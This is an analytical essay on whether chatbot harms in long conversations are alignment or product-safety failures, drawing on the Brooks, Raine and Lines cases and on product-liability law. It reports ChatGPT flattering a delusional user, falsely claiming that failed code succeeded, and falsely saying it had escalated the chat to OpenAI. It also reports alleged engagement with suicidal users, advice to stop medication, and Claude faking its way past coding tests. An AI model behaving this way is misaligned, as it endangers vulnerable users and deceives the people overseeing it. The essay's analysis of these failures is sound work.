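# Are chatbot harms in long conversations alignment failures or product-safety failures?

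## What happens in long conversations, and what the two labels claim

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that hold written conversations in ordinary language. Most of these conversations are short, such as a request for a recipe, homework help or a draft email. But some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over weeks or months, and since 2025 journalists, researchers and bereaved families have described serious harm in such conversations.

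Two patterns recur in these accounts. In delusion reinforcement, a chatbot affirms or elaborates on a user's fixed, false belief instead of questioning it. In safeguard erosion, the model's protective behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or pointing to a crisis line, weakens as the conversation gets longer. Press coverage often uses the term "AI psychosis". According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the term covers delusions that arise or deepen alongside heavy chatbot use and is not a clinical diagnosis.

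People who agree on the facts still disagree about what sort of failure this is. Some see the harms as a sign that the models are misaligned, in AI safety researchers' sense of the word, and worry about what more capable systems with the same tendencies would do. Others see the chatbots as unsafe consumer products. A third group thinks the training worked but the companies trained for the wrong thing.

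### From training to a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what comes next. The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they run huge amounts of text from books, articles and web pages through the model and adjust the weights until it predicts the next word well. The model can then plausibly continue almost any text, from a physics lecture to a spy thriller.

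Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a second model that imitates their preferences, rate highly. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this training, including its politeness, many of its refusals and some of its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, explains why in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025: "Users tend to like the models telling them that they're great".

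The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. When a user sends a message, the software assembles one long text for the model to continue. The text starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service, which the user normally does not see. The conversation so far comes next, including the model's own replies, followed by the new message. The context window is the text that the model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Its size is limited, so the software has to drop or condense something when a conversation gets too long. With memory across chats, the model can also draw on a user's previous conversations. OpenAI introduced a version of this in February 2025 and switched it on by default.

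The model that answers the five-thousandth message is usually the same model that answered the first, but its input has changed, and much of that input is now its own earlier output. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever the scene already contains.

Companies also add other systems around the model. OpenAI runs classifiers, which are smaller programs that score messages for signs of danger and can block a reply, and it has human reviewers and a support desk. "ChatGPT" refers to both the model and this whole system, and some of the disagreement about what failed comes from people having different parts in mind.

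### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after his son showed him a video about memorising its digits. Over the next 21 days Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot and came to believe that he had discovered new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He wrote to warn security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

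The New York Times article, by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman (Longreads, 2025), drew on an export of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Toner, who reviewed the transcript, placed the shift towards flattery early on, when Brooks remarked that existing methods of modelling the world seemed two-dimensional. ChatGPT's replies had been fairly straightforward until then, but it called this remark "incredibly insightful", and more flattery followed. Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy".

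Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, by the reporters' count, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Its replies also kept supporting the theory despite evidence against it. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. When the experts Brooks had contacted didn't answer, ChatGPT said it was because his findings were so serious, and later suggested that a security agency was probably watching him.

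"Delusion" may not be the right word for his state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks's therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Brooks asked for a reality check 50 times, so he didn't hold his belief very firmly, and the transcript suggests that the chatbot did much to reinforce it.

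Brooks lost faith in the discoveries after he described them to Gemini, a chatbot he used at work, which put the chance of their being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), he called the episode the most traumatic of his life and said that he had begun to have suicidal thoughts.

The reporters checked whether Gemini was simply the safer model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, and had each model write the next response to a message from Brooks. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. In one message, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

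The excerpts ran to fewer than 20 messages each, so length alone can't explain the result. Gemini rejected the story when a man laid it all out in a single message and asked whether it could be true, but went along with it when the preceding text showed an assistant already doing so. This was a small test of mid-2025 models on one man's conversation. The reporters published no success rates, used the developers' interface instead of the consumer apps, and may have tested a different version of Gemini from the one Brooks consulted. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* covers a later experiment in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not.

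Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately reviewed the full transcript. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports two contrasting findings, the first of which concerns the model. After Brooks realized the story was false, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. At one point it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The claims were persuasive enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check.

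Adler also found problems outside the model. He reports that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but nobody had connected their signal to the rest of the safety system. When Brooks wrote to customer support about the harm to him, the staff sent mostly generic replies, some with advice on personalisation settings. Adler blames a mixture of product design, model tendencies, users' styles of interaction and company support, so this one case includes evidence for both the alignment and product-safety labels.

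### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Most of what follows about his chats is their allegation. Liability was still undecided when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered the San Francisco proceedings.

Raine and Raine allege in *First Amended Complaint* that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it by late autumn, and was spending nearly four hours a day with it by March 2025. They say he repeatedly asked about suicide, and ChatGPT answered, sometimes adding crisis resources, then continued the conversation as he probed further. When he said he meant to act, they say, it gently suggested that he reach out for help and the exchange continued. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from opening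 up to his mother. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but never stopped a conversation.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its lawyers wrote in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. The company also pleaded misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

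The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe a safeguard that worked some of the time. A chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and still, on other occasions, give answers it should have withheld. The parents themselves describe it offering crisis resources.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguard eroded. Erosion would mean that protective replies became less reliable over time, and a total of 100 referrals doesn't show when they came. Parts of the complaint are evidence against a slow decline. The parents object that ChatGPT validated the boy's thoughts at his first disclosure, in December 2024, when a person might have urged him to get professional help. In another exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted and offered crisis resources, then answered one message later, after he gave an innocent reason for asking. That looks more like a safeguard that failed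 because the request was reframed than one that weakened over months.

Raine and Raine cite better evidence in two test scores from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model their son used, scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5 per cent in dialogues of several turns. The drop is large, but the longer tests may also have contained harder requests, in which case length accounts for only part of the drop.

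### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first filed suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

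A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so OpenAI's statement is good evidence that erosion happens. It is much weaker evidence on everything else, since it gives no rates and no length at which the trouble starts. Its wording could also mislead by suggesting that the training itself wears away during a chat. The weights stay the same, but the behaviour they produce gets worse as the text gets longer. A later section discusses why.

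OpenAI has since worked on the problem it described. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces changes for cases where risk emerges over time.

### Two senses of alignment

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned when what it acts to bring about matches what its developers or users intend. Some authors use a wider sense, which also requires the system to serve people's real interests. To judge whether a model does what its developer intends, we can often check its behavior against a model specification, the developer's published statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec.

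The same transcript can pass one test and fail the other, as the Raine case shows. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They say OpenAI had for years instructed the model to refuse requests for self-harm content, then in May 2024 replaced that rule with guidance to give such users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. If that is right, the replies in which ChatGPT kept talking about the subject were aligned in the narrow sense but badly failed Adam's interests. OpenAI wrote in the August post that there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended" in sensitive situations. If the replies to Adam were among those moments, they fail both tests.

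Oddly, the plaintiffs' theory implies that the model followed its instructions, while the company's own statement describes what a researcher would call misalignment in the narrow sense. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer also called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". Neither reading fully fits, because the parents say the May 2024 guidance also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and they call the combination contradictory. If OpenAI's intentions did conflict, the model could not have fully matched them.

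A transcript can also fail the narrow test because the model disobeys the company, yet pass the wide one because the model acts in the user's interest. Suppose a company runs a companion character, and its system prompt forbids the model from ever leaving the role. A user writes that he hasn't slept for three days, and the model drops the character and urges him to rest and call a friend.

The narrow test may not settle cases of delusion, because the developer's intentions were less specific. In the August post, OpenAI said that its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm. It acknowledged that if someone felt invincible after two nights without sleep, for example, ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity and subtly reinforce it. OpenAI was still working on a fix. Brooks's conversation took place three months earlier, when the model may have had no specific instruction to break.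 Brooks made his own intentions much clearer by asking for the truth more than 50 times, but he didn't get it.

### What is in dispute

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. It doesn't imply wishes or awareness. Glass, for example, is disposed to shatter. Anyone who attributes a misaligned disposition to a model is therefore predicting how it will behave in settings nobody has examined yet. ChatGPT flattered Brooks and also reported that failed programs had succeeded. The transcript alone can't show whether one tendency caused both behaviors, but if it did, we would expect the same model to report false successes in ordinary programming work too, where there is no vulnerable user.

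A capability failure happens because the system could not do the right thing, for instance because it lost track of earlier text. In a New York Times article carried by DT Next, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, offered such an explanation, saying that a chatbot in a long conversation can have difficulty recognising that it has wandered into absurd territory. Gemini's answer to Brooks rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the models of the time knew too little to see that the claims were false. A subtler version remains possible, because judging a strange story presented all at once may be easier than noticing a slow drift towards it.

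A product-safety failure is foreseeable harm from a product's design, manufacture or lack of warnings, judged without reference to any goals the product might have. Candidates in Brooks's case include OpenAI leaving cross-chat memory on by default, not acting on its classifiers' signal, and relying mainly on a line of fine print to warn that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In the Raine case, a candidate is the lack of intervention after messages were flagged. Someone could assess all of this without an opinion about how language models work internally, and the Raines are asking a court to make this kind of assessment in their claims of defective design and failure to warn.

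A chatbot's harm to a user can be a product defect whatever its cause, and it may also be a sign of misalignment in the underlying model, which would matter for every other product built on that model. Showing that a harm is a product defect therefore doesn't rule out misalignment. The questions are what these harms are evidence of and who should act on them.

If these harms are evidence of a disposition in the model, they also matter for systems that have nothing to do with companionship or mental health. The people who train and test models then have to respond, including those who build agents that work without a user present. If the harms are product-safety failures, they mostly concern a mass-market service and its vulnerable users, and the work falls to product teams, regulators and courts. If training rewarded the wrong thing, the people who decide what it rewards are responsible for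 fixing the problem.

So far, much of the outside pressure has come under the product label. A California court has coordinated a number of the mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, and many of the claims in those suits resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta. Such lawsuits can force a company to add warnings, age checks and reminders to take a break, which may well protect future users in Brooks's position. But a reminder to take a break has no effect on an agent that works through the night with nobody reading its output. If such agents have the same tendency, someone will have to look for it separately.

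## The case that the harms reveal misaligned dispositions

*AI-Induced Psychosis* gives the fullest argument that these harms are evidence about the models themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, they predict that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like today's methods.

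Yudkowsky and Soares aren't extrapolating from small social harms today to bigger ones tomorrow. They accept that chatbots have done a lot of good, including helping to diagnose illnesses that had stumped doctors. They care about the psychosis cases because the models seem to know better, and because the developers were trying to make the behaviour stop. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A chatbot can say that encouraging someone's psychosis is wrong, and can describe how to avoid it.
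2. The same chatbot encourages psychosis anyway when a conversation drifts that way.
3. Its developers didn't intend this and tried to stop it, but the behaviour continued.
4. So a model's behaviour follows only loosely from what its developers intended, even when the model can state the intention correctly.
5. That looseness would do far more damage in a more powerful system.

The inference from persistent bad behaviour to loose control depends on how Yudkowsky and Soares think training works. Developers select for outputs that score well, and many different internal tendencies could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process leaves behind "brittle proxies", tendencies that match helpfulness in ordinary conversations but not in strange ones. They compare this to evolution in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page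 of the supplement. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans did that fairly well until they invented birth control. By the same logic, developers learn little from ordinary chats about recipes and should look at strange cases, such as a man who thinks he has broken the world's encryption.

Soares has also applied the argument to suicide. He told the Guardian that Adam Raine's case was "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" in smarter systems, and that ChatGPT's creators had neither wanted nor intended what it did (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). Raine's parents, however, allege that ChatGPT worked as designed, which, if true, would make the case a poor example for Soares.

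People with less dramatic views of the future have also used the alignment label. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, many called the flattery one of the first big "alignment problems" to reach a public product, according to the technology newsletter jasmi.news.

### The John analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man called John, who agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, even in people predisposed to it. He also agrees that telling someone on the edge of a breakdown that they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. Yet he often tells this to friends who are on that edge. Yudkowsky and Soares would strongly urge against giving John enormous power, whatever his reasons for doing this and however much he helps other people.

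This is why they say the number of victims is irrelevant. If someone proved that all of John's friends would have broken down anyway, we would think he had done less damage, but we would have no more reason to trust him.

The analogy is convincing about whether to trust John but much less so about his motive. He might crave being liked, or he might be terrible at noticing when a friend is unwell, since only the narrator describes these friends as close to psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the exact reason doesn't matter. They're right about the decision whether to give John power today, but the reason matters a lot for predicting how a cleverer John would behave. Better judgement would help him if he can't tell who is unwell, but it would make him a more effective flatterer if he cares more about being liked than about his friends' health.

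### What Yudkowsky and Soares concede

They see chatbots pushing the user the same way in reply after reply, but no sign of a plan beyond the conversation. For example, they write that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. They were judging the models of August 2025.

They also expect companies to get the problem mostly under control, because it is visible and embarrassing and because current techniques are good at suppressing visible symptoms. After that, they predict that each time developers suppress one odd behaviour, another will appear, because a patch hides the behaviour without removing its source. Eventually, they think, models may become capable enough to fake whatever behaviour the engineers are looking for.

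This forecast makes the theory harder to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares only explain data after the fact. The three run the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the dispute, but they have a point here. If the behaviour's persistence through summer 2025 was evidence for the theory, its disappearance would have to be at least some evidence against it.

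The whack-a-mole prediction, that training away one harm will lead to a related one, could be tested if someone specified beforehand what would count as related. The theory would gain support if a developer trained a model to stop endorsing users' beliefs that they have cosmic missions, and the model then started endorsing hopeless business plans. An unrelated bug would not count as evidence, because all complicated software keeps producing bugs.

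### Does the model know better?

In a fresh chat, a model can usually explain why nobody should tell a sleepless man that he is a prophet. But in a real conversation, nobody tells the model that the user is psychotic. The user may start with a question about mathematics or a breakup, and each message differs only slightly from the one before. The model has to recognise the signs of psychosis before it can apply any rule about it, just as a medical student who can list the signs of mania in an exam can still miss them in a charming patient who has been talking for an hour.

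The Brooks case gives Yudkowsky and Soares a partial answer, since Gemini could identify the claims as false when given them in a new conversation. But the reporters' test can't establish whether Gemini was using that ability when it wrote encouraging replies partway through the long conversation.

A 2026 article from McGill University doubts that chatbots reason at all. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked to count the b's in "blueberries", got the number wrong before correcting itself. Letter-counting is a poor guide to how well a model reads a conversation, but the example does show that a gap between stating a rule and following it doesn't by itself reveal a motive. A chatbot can explain how to count letters and then count them wrong, and nobody infers that it is motivated to get the total wrong.

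In the companion page on nice and obedient AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT may in some sense temporarily forget what it knows when it is six hours into a conversation. They also suggest that it may be pursuing a certain kind of user satisfaction, or an upbeat rhythm in users' replies. They think a peculiar mix of factors is more likely, but admit that they can only speculate. The possibility of forgetting is a larger concession than they treat it as, because temporary forgetting is a capability failure and fits badly with their claim, in the heading of their psychosis page, that the AI knows better and "just doesn't care".

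An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would stop a conversation where the model encourages a delusion, then show the same model the transcript as somebody else's chat and ask whether the user seems unwell and what the assistant should write next. If the model still misses the problem, it probably can't recognise it. If it spots the problem but keeps encouraging the user in its own replies, inability doesn't explain its behaviour. The model might still use its ability to recognise the problem only when asked, so researchers would also insert a reminder into the original conversation and see whether the replies change.

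### The "not capable enough" objection

A model could look misaligned only because it is too weak to detect that it is harming someone. If that explains the harms, they should decrease as models get better at following long conversations, even if no one trains the models specifically to treat delusional users differently.

The best evidence against this excuse comes from the Brooks transcript. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who reviewed it, ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that Brooks was unique. So software available in 2025 could detect the pattern. This weakens the excuse for the company, but it doesn't settle what the model could do, since finding flattery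 in a finished message is easier than noticing a delusion while writing a reply.

I would put more weight on the direction of the errors than on whether software could detect them.

ChatGPT's replies to Brooks leaned overwhelmingly towards praise. A model that had merely lost track of the conversation might sometimes have been dull, confused or needlessly sceptical instead. The consistent error suggests a tendency to fall back on agreement when the model fails to recognise what is going on. The model needn't have this tendency everywhere, though, because earlier flattery in the conversation also pushed later replies towards praise.

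Differences between models also suggest that the harms reflect dispositions. In *AI Craziness Notes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an experiment in which Tim Hua tested how often various models validate a user's delusions. The rates varied a lot, and Hua called Deepseek-v3 "by far the worst model". If models of similar general ability differ that much, ability can't be the whole explanation, and how each company trained or configured its model must also matter. That would weaken both the capability objection and the idea that current training methods produce this behaviour whatever developers do.

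### How hard did the developers try?

The claim that developers tried and failed is the weakest part of the argument as it stood in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the labs had announced little about psychosis specifically by then, so they rely on OpenAI's response to sycophancy in general. Within three days of the April update, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's system prompt, telling it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later described changes to training as well, yet reports of users' delusions continued. More recent evidence addresses the separate question of whether later, more targeted fixes worked.

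The old system prompt, which Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, complicates their case. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". OpenAI surely didn't want anyone to have a breakdown, but a model that matches the mood of an increasingly excited user is partly following its instructions. OpenAI also admitted after withdrawing the update that it had no deployment tests that specifically tracked sycophancy, so it hadn't yet tried very hard to prevent it.

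Yudkowsky himself has suggested that the companies lacked a reason to try. He told the New York Times, in a passage quoted by Longreads, that to a corporation a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". If he is right, the behaviour persisted partly because companies lacked an incentive to remove it, so its persistence is weaker evidence that they could not. Supporting the argument requires cases where a developer made a serious, well-measured attempt to remove the behaviour and it persisted.

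### Base rates

ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users in August 2025, by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, and about 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. At that rate, six million of those users would have one. If their first episodes were spread evenly over sixty years, there would be about 100,000 a year, or almost 2,000 a week, even if chatbots caused none of them. Some of those people would happen to be heavy users at the time, so a few hundred alarming stories can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis.

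In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is. He surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog, without telling them the subject beforehand, and asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of it. They reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people close to them, which gives roughly one case per 8,000 people, and he rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. He checked the method by estimating how many people are called Michael or have an identical twin, and came close to the known figures.

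Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from the descriptions. Nineteen people already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 had major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had picked up odd beliefs but remained mostly normal. Only six had no reported risk factor and seemed fully psychotic, so he put the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

These are second-hand reports, and the respondents had already decided that AI was involved. But even if the strict rate is right, there would be about 2,000 cases a year in a population of 200 million, compared with about 100,000 ordinary first episodes by the rough calculation above. An effect that size would be hard to see in hospital admissions, so the lack of a visible rise wouldn't rule it out.

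Eugene Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and people dispute whether he was already unwell. In the New York Times article that Longreads excerpts, he and his mother say that he had never had a mental illness that could explain the belief. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) was unconvinced, pointing out that Torres had prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine, and had raised the idea of living in a simulation himself. Gruber concluded that ChatGPT "fed the delusions of an already unwell person", but added that he wasn't defending its answers.

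Yudkowsky and Soares think ChatGPT's behavior was bad enough even if, as Gruber argues, Torres was already unwell. ChatGPT told Torres to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. That advice was no better for someone already unwell, and arguably worse. Their argument requires only that a model encourages some delusional people, even a few, whether or not those people would have become ill without it.

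This reply answers the objection about causes, but frequency still matters. A collection of terrible transcripts can't establish a disposition if nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. We need to know how often the model encourages the delusion in conversations with delusional users. Barnett and colleagues call such behaviours rare, which is surely true across all chats, but they could still be common in chats with people who are losing touch with reality. Tests with simulated users, like Hua's, can measure that rate directly, unlike counts of victims.

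### Human or alien

Barnett and colleagues also object to Yudkowsky and Soares presenting a list of misbehaviour that includes the psychosis cases as evidence of "alien drives". They think every item on the list is distinctly human, since people flatter each other and encourage friends' bad ideas. They add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, controls behaviour much more finely than evolution does, because evolution can only act through genes. In their view, you largely get what you train for, much as a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too.

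The case for a misaligned disposition doesn't depend on alien motives. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that the chatbot cases don't show anything alien, since eager flattery is familiar in people. But a reader who replied to their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the question of alien motives a red herring, because a single human with ordinary selfish preferences could also be disastrous if they became superintelligent.

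Another reply there was that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That may be a fair defence of the book as a whole, but it can't defend the argument from chatbots, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as observational evidence and which has to be judged as such.

### What the argument would need to reach advanced AI

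The chatbot cases are strong evidence against the hope that models are "aligned by default", meaning that they turn out well-behaved without special effort. Companies trained these models to be helpful and inoffensive, but some of the models still told unwell people to stop taking their medication. Concluding that more advanced systems will be dangerous requires much more support.

The tendency would have to appear outside emotional conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares give a possible example on the companion page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes faked its way past tests on hard coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught, then did it again in less obvious places. As in the psychosis cases, the model could acknowledge the rule but kept breaking it. To show that the two behaviours have a common cause, researchers would have to find that they rise and fall together across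 models, or that training against one changes the other.

The tendency would also have to persist as models become more capable. If models stop encouraging delusions once they can recognise them, the capability explanation was mostly right and there is less reason to worry as systems improve. There is more reason to worry if they recognise a delusion and still encourage it, perhaps more subtly.

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and patching them. They also argue that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power at which developers can keep doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this stops working once a system is powerful enough that its first serious failure can't be undone. The chatbot cases give some support to both views. OpenAI responded once the harm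 became public, which happened because users, families and reporters came forward with transcripts. Developers have much less evidence of what to correct when no one reads the transcripts or when a model behaves well only during tests.

The chatbot cases can't establish the last step of the argument, that a habit of agreeing with users would develop into a goal that a system pursues for months against opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares saw no such long-term strategy in the chatbots, and they warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence. But an agent working alone overnight could do damage without a strategy if it had the habit ChatGPT showed when it told Brooks that its attacks on encryption had succeeded, though they had made little progress.

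## The case that the harms are product defects

A product liability case over a chatbot depends mainly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, whether the chatbot's design contributed, and whether a safer design was available. The person suing doesn't have to show whether the chatbot cares about being liked or has lost track of the conversation. Similarly, if a space heater falls over and sets fire to a curtain, the family can point out that a cheap switch would have cut the power when it tipped, and the manufacturer can fit that switch to the next model.

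In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for an early group of people suing OpenAI list the features of ChatGPT they consider defective: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. They say these features foster psychological dependency. Some of them, such as memory, are ordinary product settings that OpenAI could change without learning more about how the model works internally.

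Some repairs also don't depend on what caused the harm. OpenAI might have helped Allan Brooks by acting on the classifiers that Steven Adler described, whether ChatGPT's flattery came from a misaligned disposition or a confused model.

A company doesn't need a theory of the model to foresee the harm in general terms, either. If it has hundreds of millions of users, it can be sure that some of them are manic or suicidal on any given day, even if it can't tell which ones. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now*, which sets out the case for claimants, adds that people with mental illness are the most likely to use chatbots intensively. If so, vulnerable people make up a larger share of those having very long conversations than of ChatGPT's users as a whole.

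### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to focus on products. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. A long chain of causes connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points.

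Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI psychosis" as a harmful effect of sycophancy that took most observers by surprise, and as an example of people and technology interacting in ways that nobody could predict from the technology alone. Cars and social media had unpredictable effects too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that trying to prevent all harm in advance won't work, so institutions should be resilient, meaning able to react quickly to harms they didn't foresee.

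They also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system should sit outside it, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. For a chatbot, an outside limit could be a person who reads flagged messages or a classifier that stops a conversation. Either could work even if the model has bad dispositions.

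Narayanan and Kapoor's account of surprise could weaken a lawsuit, though, because a company can say that it didn't foresee what most observers didn't foresee. They note that many people, including themselves, had warned about chatbots and mental health by analogy with social media. But they distinguish between expecting some effect on mental health and predicting which effects will emerge and how to avoid them, and a defence lawyer could use that distinction.

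The defense that a company didn't know about the problem becomes less useful over time. Brooks's conversation took place before OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations, so the company could still dispute how much it knew. It would have a much harder time claiming surprise about a conversation in 2026.

### What counts as a defect

American product liability law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. If one ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung, it has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what the maker intended. If the plan makes every ladder too narrow to stand up safely, the ladders have a design defect. If the ladders are safe on concrete but sink into wet grass, the maker may be liable for failing to warn people. An injured person has to show that the maker was careless to win a negligence claim, but not to win under strict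 liability.

California has two tests for a design defect, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Juries applying the second test consider how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

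A claimant needs to succeed on only one test. Unusually, the risk-benefit test requires the maker to justify the design once the claimant shows that it caused the injury, which helps claimants. But the consumer-expectations test is available only where everyday experience gives people a clear idea of how safe the product should be. Defence lawyers writing about the chatbot suits in Mondaq expect the design claims to depend on evidence of feasible alternative designs.

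### Michael Lines

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 July 2026. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* (2026), describes his claims. Lines alleges that conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 escalated a manic episode into a delusion that lasted for weeks. He says he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he took medication for his disorder, but that it went along with his belief that he was Jesus Christ and eventually claimed to be divine too. He also says it encouraged him when he told it that he wanted to end his life. He attempted suicide and survived. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filing.

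This case doesn't seem to involve a manufacturing defect. Nothing in the reported claims suggests that Lines got a faulty copy of GPT-4o, and very many people used the same model.

He has a better argument under the consumer-expectations test. You don't need to understand language models to think that a chatbot shouldn't pose as a god to a man who has told it he is taking medication for bipolar disorder. OpenAI could answer that ordinary people have no settled expectations of such a new technology, or that they expect a chatbot to play along with whatever they write.

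The risk-benefit test would require the jury to compare GPT-4o with a safer alternative. Lines wants the court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations about self-harm. That might have prevented the final exchange, but it wouldn't have affected the weeks of religious delusion that came first. Cutting someone off just after they have disclosed suicidal thoughts could also be dangerous.

Lines's complaint that OpenAI failed to flag his chats for human review fits the delusion better. A reviewer who saw that a man on bipolar medication now thought he was Jesus would probably have been alarmed. But a filter broad enough to flag Lines's chats would also send reviewers the private conversations of many religious people who aren't ill. How many would depend on the filter's accuracy, which a trial could reveal.

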